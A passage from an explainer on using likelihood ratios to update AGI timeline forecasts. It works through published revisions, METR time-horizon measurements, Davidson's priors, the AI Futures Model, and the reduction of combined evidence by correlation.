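For events by 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. A question was more informative if its answer would change a forecaster's belief more on average, taking into account how likely the event was. Even so, the best of the 2030 questions would remove only about 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, and 1.3% of the experts'. The samples were tiny, and the outcome was extinction rather than the date of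 AGI, so the figures can't be applied to timelines. But they make it less surprising that ordinary news about AI has a ratio near 1.

The study also shows why it is worth trying more than one description of an event. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why the experts treated a "warning shot" as such bad news, when a frightening incident might also make governments take the risk seriously. The institute replied that its question was about AI systems restricting people's rights. In another of its projects, a similar group said that incidents that killed many people or caused great damage would lower their probability of extinction. "A warning shot happens" covers both kinds of event, and for that group the direction of the update depended on which kind it was.

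### Reading a ratio off a published revision

Forecasters rarely publish likelihoods, but many publish their probabilities before and after some period. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the likelihood ratio that the revision implies.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she defines this as AI with as much impact as the industrial revolution, enough to make the economy grow ten times faster. In 2022 she raised the 15% to 35%. The odds went from 0.18 to 0.54, so the implied ratio is about 3. (Dividing 35% by 15% gives 2.3, which is the relative risk.)

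This ratio compares arrival by 2036 with everything later, and a different cut-off gives a different ratio. Cotra's probability for 2050 went from 50% to 60% in the same revision, which implies a ratio of only 1.5. The revision mostly made early dates more likely than dates in the 2040s and did less to rule out very late ones.

It would also be wrong to credit the whole factor of 3 to AI news. Cotra attributed it to two years of observation and of further thought, and several of her main reasons were of the second kind:

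- She had decided that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, where she had earlier imagined AI doing nearly all remote work. That lowered the bar.
- She had found that her report underestimated the computing power a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.
- She now gave more weight to the possibility that scaling up language models would be enough.

The actual developments were that larger models had kept improving, which Cotra called a modest update, and that scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. Even if these had accounted for the entire factor of 3, the average ratio would have been only about 1.05 per month. A published revision can also understate the evidence. Cotra worried that a large change would make her earlier views look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to revise them too slowly.

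Her revision toward an earlier date has held up well so far. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that her original forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, and that most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Other revisions imply ratios on both sides of 1. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) rated very short timelines "roughly half as likely" as before, a ratio of about one half or a little less. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts only slightly earlier, which implies a ratio just above 1.

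### Developments far from 1

A ratio is far from 1 when one of the hypotheses makes the development very unlikely and the other doesn't. The clearest example favoring the short hypothesis is AI doing research unaided. Suppose that by the end of 2028 AI systems choose their own research problems in several sciences, work on them for months without human direction, and produce results that specialists use. A forecaster might give this a probability of 36% under the short hypothesis and 3% under the long one. The ratio of 12 would raise a 30% probability of the short hypothesis to 84%. The 3% covers worlds where AI can do science but can't do some other part of human work until after 2040, or where governments stop AGI just before it is built.

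Years of stagnation would be about equally strong evidence in the other direction. If the best models of late 2029 were hardly better than those of 2026, although companies had spent freely and nobody had restricted them, only a sudden jump could still bring AGI by the end of 2030. If the likelihood of such stagnation is 2% under the short-timeline hypothesis and 20% under the long one, the ratio is 0.1, and a 30% probability of short timelines falls to 4%.

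Loose descriptions can make either kind of event seem to have happened already. In 2025 the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. GPT-5 arguably did research unaided in this case, but only on one problem, which a person had presumably given it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

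A much more famous candidate appeared on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof.

Before estimating a ratio, a forecaster has to decide whether the event took place. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, but the theorem in the code might not be quite the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, pointed to this risk when he put the chance that the proof was correct at 98% to 99%, as reported in *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

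The checks described in the press are strong enough to treat the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis as correct when updating. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem matched the library's own statement of the hypothesis. In Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that he had checked the proof on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, and Maynard said that no human fully understood it yet. By early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the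 prize. Its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny, so a forecaster who had defined the event as "wins the prize" would have to wait until late 2028 at the earliest.

The ratio depends more on how much of the work was Claude's. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work toward the right setting and Claude had then supplied the decisive step. He also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that the two had worked on the proof for about six weeks. Claude made a major original contribution, but an expert had chosen the problem and the approach.

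The proof was also a surprise. An earlier attempt had produced a partial result, which Anthropic said "couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself". In August the company did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both likelihoods should therefore be low, but two low likelihoods can have any ratio. With invented likelihoods, the procedure might give these results for 2026.

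| Description | If short | If long | Ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps to solve a well-known open problem in mathematics | 97% | 88% | 1.1 | 32% |
| AI supplies a decisive step in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 3% | 1% | 3 | 56% |
| The same, with a mathematician choosing the approach | 2% | 0.9% | 2.2 | 49% |
| The same, with AI choosing the approach itself | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 81% |

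The first row's description leaves out nearly everything remarkable about the event. OpenAI had already claimed in September to have solved another of the Clay Institute's problems, so by November the description also fitted that earlier claim. The second row combines the third and fourth, so its ratio of 3 includes some credit to Claude for a feat that did not occur. The third row is closest to what Alpöge described.

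The 0.9% is the weakest number in this estimate. Mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check an answer completely, so a system can try many ideas and discard the ones that fail. If timelines are long because AI remains poor at learning on the job, it might still excel at checkable problems, and such a proof might be nearly as likely as under short timelines. If the 0.9% were 1.5%, the ratio would fall to 1.3. A reasonable range is 1.3 to 2.2, which raises a 30% probability of short timelines to between 36% and 49%. A forecaster who had already raised the estimate after OpenAI's claim should probably stay near the bottom of that range, since the two results have much in common.

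The date of the announcement doesn't help distinguish the two hypotheses. The announcement came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect". A company's stock-market launch can move an announcement by a week under either hypothesis. If AGI were still decades away, it would be much harder to explain a system finding its own approach to a result of similar importance in biology or economics, where no program can certify the answer.

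## Calculating a ratio from a quantitative timeline model

A quantitative timeline model is a set of equations for AI progress with uncertain inputs, such as the growth of computing power. The forecaster runs it thousands of times, each time drawing a new value for every input from a plausible range. Each run produces a simulated future with a date for AGI (or none) and a path of AI progress, which includes quantities that will soon be reported, such as the next flagship model's time horizon.

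Calculating a likelihood ratio from these futures is mostly counting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 runs produce 3,000 short-timeline futures with AGI by the end of 2030, 3,000 with AGI between 2031 and 2040, and 4,000 long-timeline futures with AGI later or never. The next model then turns out to have a time horizon of 30 hours. If the simulated horizon was between 28 and 32 hours in 240 of the short-timeline futures (8%) and 160 of the long-timeline futures (4%), the likelihood ratio is 2 in favor of short timelines.

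Dividing each percentage by the width of the band gives a probability density, and the width cancels when one density goes over the other. The ratio is therefore one predictive density divided by another, where x is the observed value:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{p(x \mid S)}{p(x \mid L)}$$

Discarding every future outside the band gives the same answer. The odds of short to long timelines were 3,000 to 4,000 before the reading and are 240 to 160 among the remaining futures, so they have doubled.

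The forecaster needs to add measurement error to the simulated horizons before counting, because METR's measurement will differ somewhat from the AI model's true ability. The inputs must also predate the news, because a forecaster who refits the growth rate to include the new AI model and then calculates a ratio from it is using the same evidence twice.

### GPT-5's time horizon

A simple enough model doesn't require a simulation. Suppose time horizons grow exponentially, and the only question in early 2025 is whether they double every four months or every seven. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-5 about 5.4 months later. With a doubling time of d months, the prediction for GPT-5 is

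$$60 \times 2^{5.4/d} \text{ minutes}$$

The prediction is 153 minutes if d is 4 and 102 minutes if d is 7. METR's revised test suite gave 214 minutes for GPT-5, which is 0.48 doublings above the four-month prediction and 1.06 above the seven-month prediction.

How strongly this favours the faster trend depends on how far readings usually fall from a trend that is correct. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ doublings, the ratio is

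$$\exp\left(\frac{1.06^2 - 0.48^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With an error of one doubling, about two thirds of readings fall between half the trend value and twice it. The densities are then 0.355 and 0.227, and the ratio is 1.6. The ratio rises to 3.5 with an error of 0.6 doublings and to over 100 with an error of 0.3. A forecaster who believed that readings fall that close to the trend would therefore have become almost certain of the four-month doubling time after a single test result.

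METR's intervals help to choose between these. They run from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and from 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Read as 95% intervals, they imply errors of about 0.5 and 0.4 doublings, or 0.7 for the difference between the models if the errors are independent. Some of the error in the difference cancels because both models attempted the same tasks. But models also scatter around a trend for reasons unrelated to measurement, such as one company being ahead of the rest or releasing a model early. An error of 0.6 doublings is therefore close to the smallest that a forecaster could defend, and 1 is reasonable.

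The choice of test suite matters about as much. On METR's original suite, GPT-5 had 137 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 56. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the GPT-5 figure alongside 92 minutes for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. The original figures imply a doubling every 4.2 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, while the revised figures imply a doubling every 2.9 months for the same models.

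| Comparison | Ratio if the error is 1 doubling | Ratio if the error is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Revised suite, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 to 214 minutes) | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Original suite, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 to 137 minutes) | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Revised suite, from o3 (121 to 214 minutes) | 1.04 | 1.1 |
| Original suite, from o3 (92 to 137 minutes) | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The ratios that start from o3 are lower because o3's horizon was already above both trends. Most of the surprise in early 2025 came from o3, so anyone who updated on it in April had little left to learn from GPT-5's horizon in August.

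Even if GPT-5 had matched the four-month prediction exactly, the ratio would have been only 1.2, assuming an error of one doubling, because the two predictions are just 0.6 doublings apart after 5.4 months. The gap grows to 1.3 doublings after one year and 2.6 after two. A measurement exactly on the faster trend would give a ratio of 2.3 at one year and 27 at two, so waiting provides more evidence than studying any one release closely.

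### The limits of METR's measurements

The measurement is weakest for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only five of the revised suite's 31 longest tasks and uses estimates for the rest. The suite also has few tasks that the best models fail, so measurements at the top of the scale are imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

New tasks can change the trend as well as individual models' measured horizons. METR's revision cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, but accepts this because it considers the new suite better overall. A prediction made on one suite and scored on the other can therefore be off by half a doubling because of the change in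 tasks alone.

Growth rates seem more reliable than levels. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. This uncertainty in the level matters most to forecasters who assume that AGI needs a horizon of some particular length, since their dates depend on it. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which the check did not cover, the doubling time could be wrong too.

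The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be easier at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. In the refitted results, difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was at the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the fast growth that followed it was relatively easy to achieve. The growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 was above that range.

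A horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that on software work that is cheap to check, the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. The post's author had expected a factor of 4. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the post puts the horizon two or three times below METR's figure. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months each, so the mix of tasks can outweigh any disagreement about the trend. (The gap between benchmarks and real work shows up in company data too: OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours at 46%, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to extrapolating METR's chart for this reason.)

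METR tried to fix some of these problems in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new tests of the abilities that matter for AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

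Those two results are the most informative part of the update for comparing short and long timelines. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so fast growth on checkable tasks is likely under both hypotheses. A long-timeline hypothesis in which AI remains poor at judgment predicts slow improvement on the other tasks, while a short-timeline hypothesis requires them to catch up within a few years. METR's new tasks can be used to measure this difference, but a single measurement can't show how fast performance is improving.

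### From a doubling time to a date for AGI

A trend with either doubling time could lead to AGI early or late, depending on what AGI requires, so a likelihood ratio between the two doubling times is not yet a likelihood ratio between short and long timelines.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the four-month trend has a probability of 70% if timelines are short and 30% if they are long, and assigns the remaining probability in each case to the seven-month trend. With an error of one doubling, GPT-5's 214 minutes has a density of 0.7 × 0.355 + 0.3 × 0.227 = 0.32 under the short hypothesis and 0.27 under the long one. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.2, and a ratio of 1.2 raises a 30% probability of short timelines to 34%. With an error of 0.6 doublings, the ratio falls from 3.5 to 1.6, and a ratio of 1.6 raises the same 30% to 40%.

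The same measurement can also count against the very shortest timelines. Before GPT-5, Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. The published figure of 137 minutes was 1.8 doublings short of that. The likelihood ratio for the eight-hour scenario over a four-month trend is about 0.2, assuming an error of one doubling. So GPT-5's horizon slightly favoured four-month doublings over seven-month ones, and counted heavily against much faster growth than either. Whether that shortens or lengthens a forecaster's timeline depends on which of the three scenarios they had given most of the probability.

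### Years without AGI

In 2021, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model that uses no benchmarks and treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. In this model, a year without AGI counts as a development. If one hypothesis gives AGI a 10% chance each year and another gives it 1%, a year without AGI has a likelihood of 90% under the first and 99% under the second. The likelihood ratio of the first to the second is therefore 0.91. It falls to 0.39 after ten years without AGI and to 0.1 after about 24.

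Those theories concern the annual chance, but a year without AGI can be stronger evidence when a hypothesis has a deadline. If AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and each year from 2026 to 2030 is equally likely, there is an 80% probability that 2026 passes without it. Under the long hypothesis that probability is 100%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8, which lowers a 30% probability of the short hypothesis to 26%. But few people who expect AGI by 2030 gave 2026 as much as 20% of the chance, and at 5% the ratio is 0.95.

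Since nobody knows the annual chance, Davidson estimates it from the record of failure. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains how. The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for events that have never happened, which gives AGI a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next year after n years without it. The rule is far too bold at the start. At the Dartmouth conference of 1956, usually considered the beginning of AI research, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson's version has two adjustable inputs:

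$$P(\text{AGI next year} \mid n \text{ years without it}) = \frac{v}{v/f + n}$$

Here f is the chance of success in the first year, and v, the number of "virtual successes", determines how much weight the forecaster gives to f. Suppose f is 1 in 100. With v = 1, a hundred years without success halve the annual chance to 1 in 200. With v = 10, they lower it only to 1 in 110. Laplace's rule is the special case with f = 1/2 and v = 1.

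Davidson uses v = 1 for most of the analysis and bases f on how long other ambitious technologies and mathematical conjectures took. The result depends mostly on the choice of comparisons. For example, an f of 1 in 300 gives an annual chance of 1 in 365 after the 65 years without AGI from 1957 to 2021, and a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Another year without AGI would lower the annual chance only to 1 in 366, so someone who holds this model should barely change their forecast.

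The answer changes if a trial is something other than a year. Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. A year in which that amount triples then contains about 110 trials, so if AGI doesn't arrive that year, the evidence against it is much stronger. The years ahead also contain many more chances of success, and the central estimate for 2036 rises to 15%. Davidson's average over three definitions of a trial is about 8%.

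Davidson lists as a weakness that the model doesn't account for how close current systems are to AGI. In 2022 Epoch AI thought this made the near-term probabilities too high, because AI was so far from AGI. By 2026 it probably makes them too low. The model treats 2025, the year of GPT-5, exactly like a year in the 1970s with no notable progress. It is therefore a sensible prior to hold before looking at AI news, but it doesn't help in assessing a new release.

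### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model is designed to use what Davidson's leaves out. It simulates the growth of "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and includes the effect of AI speeding up the research that produces those improvements. Its main milestone on the way to AGI is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. The hard part is deciding how much effective compute that takes. Since August 2026, the model has had three ways of doing this, called anchors.

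The oldest anchor is METR's time horizon. The forecaster estimates what horizon an Automated Coder would need and how fast horizons grow. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added the other two anchors because the required horizon had been so hard to guess. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The other is the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The forecaster extends that trend to the revenue that a company with an Automated Coder might have.

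Uplift is the authors' favourite, and its simplest version fits on one line. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the authors assume that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo put the uplift in August 2026 at 2, the doubling time of the excess at 5 months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The remaining wait is

$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

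which leads to May 2028. The weak point is the present uplift. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because developers who valued AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to autumn 2027. A trustworthy new measurement of uplift would therefore be a fairly diagnostic development in this model, more so than most benchmark scores.

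The authors' median dates for the Automated Coder have moved as follows.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Only some of this movement reflects new evidence about the world. The December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model, largely because its authors now expected less help from AI in the years before full automation. They changed that expectation after rethinking the equations, not in response to a release.

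In April 2026, by contrast, news mattered a good deal. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites new models that kept to the fast horizon trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The project also switched to METR's revised suite, which changed how horizons were measured. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder needs (at 80% success) from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold cut is 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace, so roughly a third of his 1.5-year shift came from this judgment. It is a legitimate response to evidence, but another forecaster could have tried the same model and kept the requirement at three years.

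The smaller shift in August came with the new anchors. All three gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs for each anchor and the authors admit they may have favored values that fit their existing views. Brendan Halstead, forecasting for the first time, arrived at January 2029. Lifland's range was far wider than Kokotajlo's, with a 10% chance that the Automated Coder comes after October 2070.

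### Growth that is faster than exponential

The modelers and their critics disagree most about whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. The case for this acceleration is partly conceptual, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. But METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the input for this acceleration alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model omits time horizons and has 8 parameters, compared with the AI Futures Model's 33.

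The blogger titotal criticized the idea in June 2025, in a long post on the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over research very quickly. In that model's accelerating case, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years wherever it starts. The starting point therefore hardly matters. Going from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 31 months, while starting from one second, a horizon 3,600 times shorter, takes 41 months. Under steady doubling, starting from one second instead of one hour would add more than four years.

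This was titotal's most damaging point, because a new model can hardly change a forecast that barely depends on present ability. Titotal also objected that nobody had properly checked the curve against past data, and that many other curves would have fitted the few points equally well.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied publicly, accepting several of the errors and changing the model, but they defended accelerating growth on conceptual grounds and said that they had never relied on the model alone. An infinite horizon does require acceleration at some stage, but that doesn't establish whether it has begun, or whether 10% is the right amount. Another blogger, nostalgebraist, thought the model gave readers no new reason to expect an early explosion of AI ability if they didn't already accept the arguments for one. This seriously limits the model's use for a likelihood ratio. If an assumption determines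 which simulated futures are short, the ratio for any development will mostly measure how well the development fits that assumption.

Data can still rule out particular versions of acceleration. A commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August, so the horizon would have had to double every six weeks to stay on the curve. That is strong evidence against that curve, but not against a gentler acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes the recent growth to the expansion of reinforcement learning, as Kokotajlo earlier did, and predicts that the pace of about tenfold a year will slow in 2026 or 2027. On this account, a slowdown in 2027 would count against acceleration without ruling out AGI by 2030; the post's own median is about three years.

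### A speed-up that the model hardly expected

In November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic, separate from METR's new benchmarks, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was making progress very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3.

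Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone caused a speed-up of 1.7. Their forecasts were less than three months old, and even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the boldest, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. In response, they kept only the simulated futures with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026 and checked when those futures produced a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The median date was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, because futures that fit both figures tend to be accelerating less steeply. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

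All the authors now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows down. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also suspects many people are catching up on evidence they should have used months earlier.

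Filtering is the right calculation if the model is right. But when a model gives an observation less than 4%, the observation is also evidence against the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speed-up of 1.7 occurs in 6% of the short futures and 0.1% of the long ones. The ratio is 60, which would raise a 30% probability of short timelines to 96%. Now allow a one-in-ten chance that the model misdescribes how AI speeds up research, or that METR's estimate is badly off, and suppose that in those cases a report of 1.7 has a 20% probability under either hypothesis. The ratio becomes

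$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.06 + 0.1 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.074}{0.0209} \approx 3.5$$

and the 30% rises only to 60%. At a one-in-three chance of such an error, the ratio would be 1.6.

Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between those figures. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report as proprietary, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the report's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why their model's forecast was wrong but reached no firm conclusion, so even one in ten may be too favorable to the model.

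## Whether many weak developments add up to a large update

Reports as striking as METR's study of Anthropic are rare. Most news about AI has a likelihood ratio near 1, but there is a great deal of it, and small ratios can multiply into a large one. Suppose a forecaster sees 25 developments in two and a half years and judges each of them 1.1 times as probable under the short hypothesis as under the long one. The combined ratio is

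$$1.1^{25} \approx 10.8$$

A forecaster who started at 30% would end at 82%, although no single development moved the estimate by more than 2.5 percentage points. On this argument, people who dismiss each release as minor can miss a large change in the total evidence. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on a condition that AI news rarely meets.

### Independence within each hypothesis

In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good credits Turing with the theorem that likelihood ratios multiply if the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis and also independent given its negation. The evidence doesn't have to be independent overall.

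Suppose two developments each have a probability of 60% under the short hypothesis and 30% under the long one, and that they are independent within each hypothesis. A forecaster who gives short timelines a 30% probability gives the second development a 39% chance. If the first one happens, that probability of short timelines rises to 46%, and the chance of the second development rises to 44%. The two developments are correlated for this forecaster only because both depend on which hypothesis is true, so their likelihood ratios of 2 still multiply to give a combined ratio of 4.

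Multiplying fails when the first development would make the second more probable even to someone who already knew which hypothesis was true. The general rule, which always holds, is

$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid S)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid L)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid S)}{P(E_1 \mid L)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, S)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, L)}$$

The last fraction is the ratio for the second development once the first has happened, and it can be much closer to 1 than the ratio for the second development alone. In an example from *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, someone's theory of AI implied that a model like GPT-4 was unlikely, and that training it on human ratings would probably fail. Such a model was built and the training worked, which counts against the theory. Researchers later found that LoRA, a method of adjusting a model with little compute, works too. This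 hardly counts against the theory again, because under nearly any theory LoRA was likely to work once the earlier training had.

Pathways create the same problem, because the short and long hypotheses are mixtures of pathways and, according to Good, independence usually requires each hypothesis to assign definite probabilities to the evidence. In the earlier example of an on-trend release, steady progress had a weight of 70% under the short hypothesis and 60% under the long one, and the release had a ratio of 0.45/0.40, or 1.125. After that release, both hypotheses consist mostly of steady pathways, so a second on-trend model has a ratio of only 1.03. The combined ratio cannot exceed 0.7/0.6, or 1.17, however many models land on the trend. A forecaster who multiplied by 1.125 each time would get a combined ratio of 19 after 25 models.

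### What correlation does to the total

Dependence is easiest to calculate when the developments resemble repeated measurements. Suppose each is a noisy reading with errors that follow a bell curve, all are equally informative, and any two of them have the same correlation ρ within each hypothesis. Then n readings are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The formula comes from averaging. If one reading has variance σ², the average of n correlated readings has variance σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n, while the average of m independent readings has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

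With 25 readings and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is about 3, and the combined ratio falls from 11 to 1.3.

| Correlation | 25 developments are worth | Combined ratio | 30% becomes | Limit of the ratio for any number of developments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 10.8 | 82% | none |
| 0.03 | 14.5 | 4.0 | 63% | 24 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 46% | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 36% | 1.4 |

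Even a correlation of 0.03, too small to notice by following the news, removes more than half of the combined ratio. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is why the table includes the last column. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reaches the same general conclusion, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

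Nobody has measured ρ for AI news, but it is probably well above 0.03. AI companies buy most of their chips from the same few suppliers, so a new generation of chips, or a shortage, affects many models in the same year. They also use similar methods, so when reinforcement learning began to work well, scores rose at several companies at once. And they copy one another, so one company's discovery leads to half a dozen releases.

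When companies copy the same method, multiplying the ratios for their releases can badly overstate the evidence. Suppose the probability that somebody discovers a new training method this year is 40% under the short hypothesis and 30% under the long one. If the method is discovered, each of five companies has a 90% chance of releasing a much better model. Otherwise, none of them will. Each release on its own has a ratio of 1.33, and multiplying the five gives 4.2, which would raise a 30% belief to 64%. But after the first release we know that the method exists, so the other four are equally probable under both hypotheses. The correct total is therefore 1.33, which raises the belief to 36%. In such cases the forecaster should count the ratio for the common cause once, then consider what each release adds for someone who already knows about that cause.

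### How much evidence to expect

A forecaster can also work out in advance how much evidence a kind of development is likely to provide. One lists the possible outcomes, takes the weight of evidence of each, and averages the weights according to how probable the outcomes are if a given hypothesis is true. Good calls the result the expected weight of evidence, and recalls that Turing used it to judge the Banbury procedure before anyone had run it. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on under the true hypothesis and q₁, q₂ and so on under its rival, it is

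$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Statisticians call this sum the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how different two probability distributions are. *Products of Weighted Logic Programs* (2010) points out that it isn't strictly a distance, because it can change when you swap p and q.

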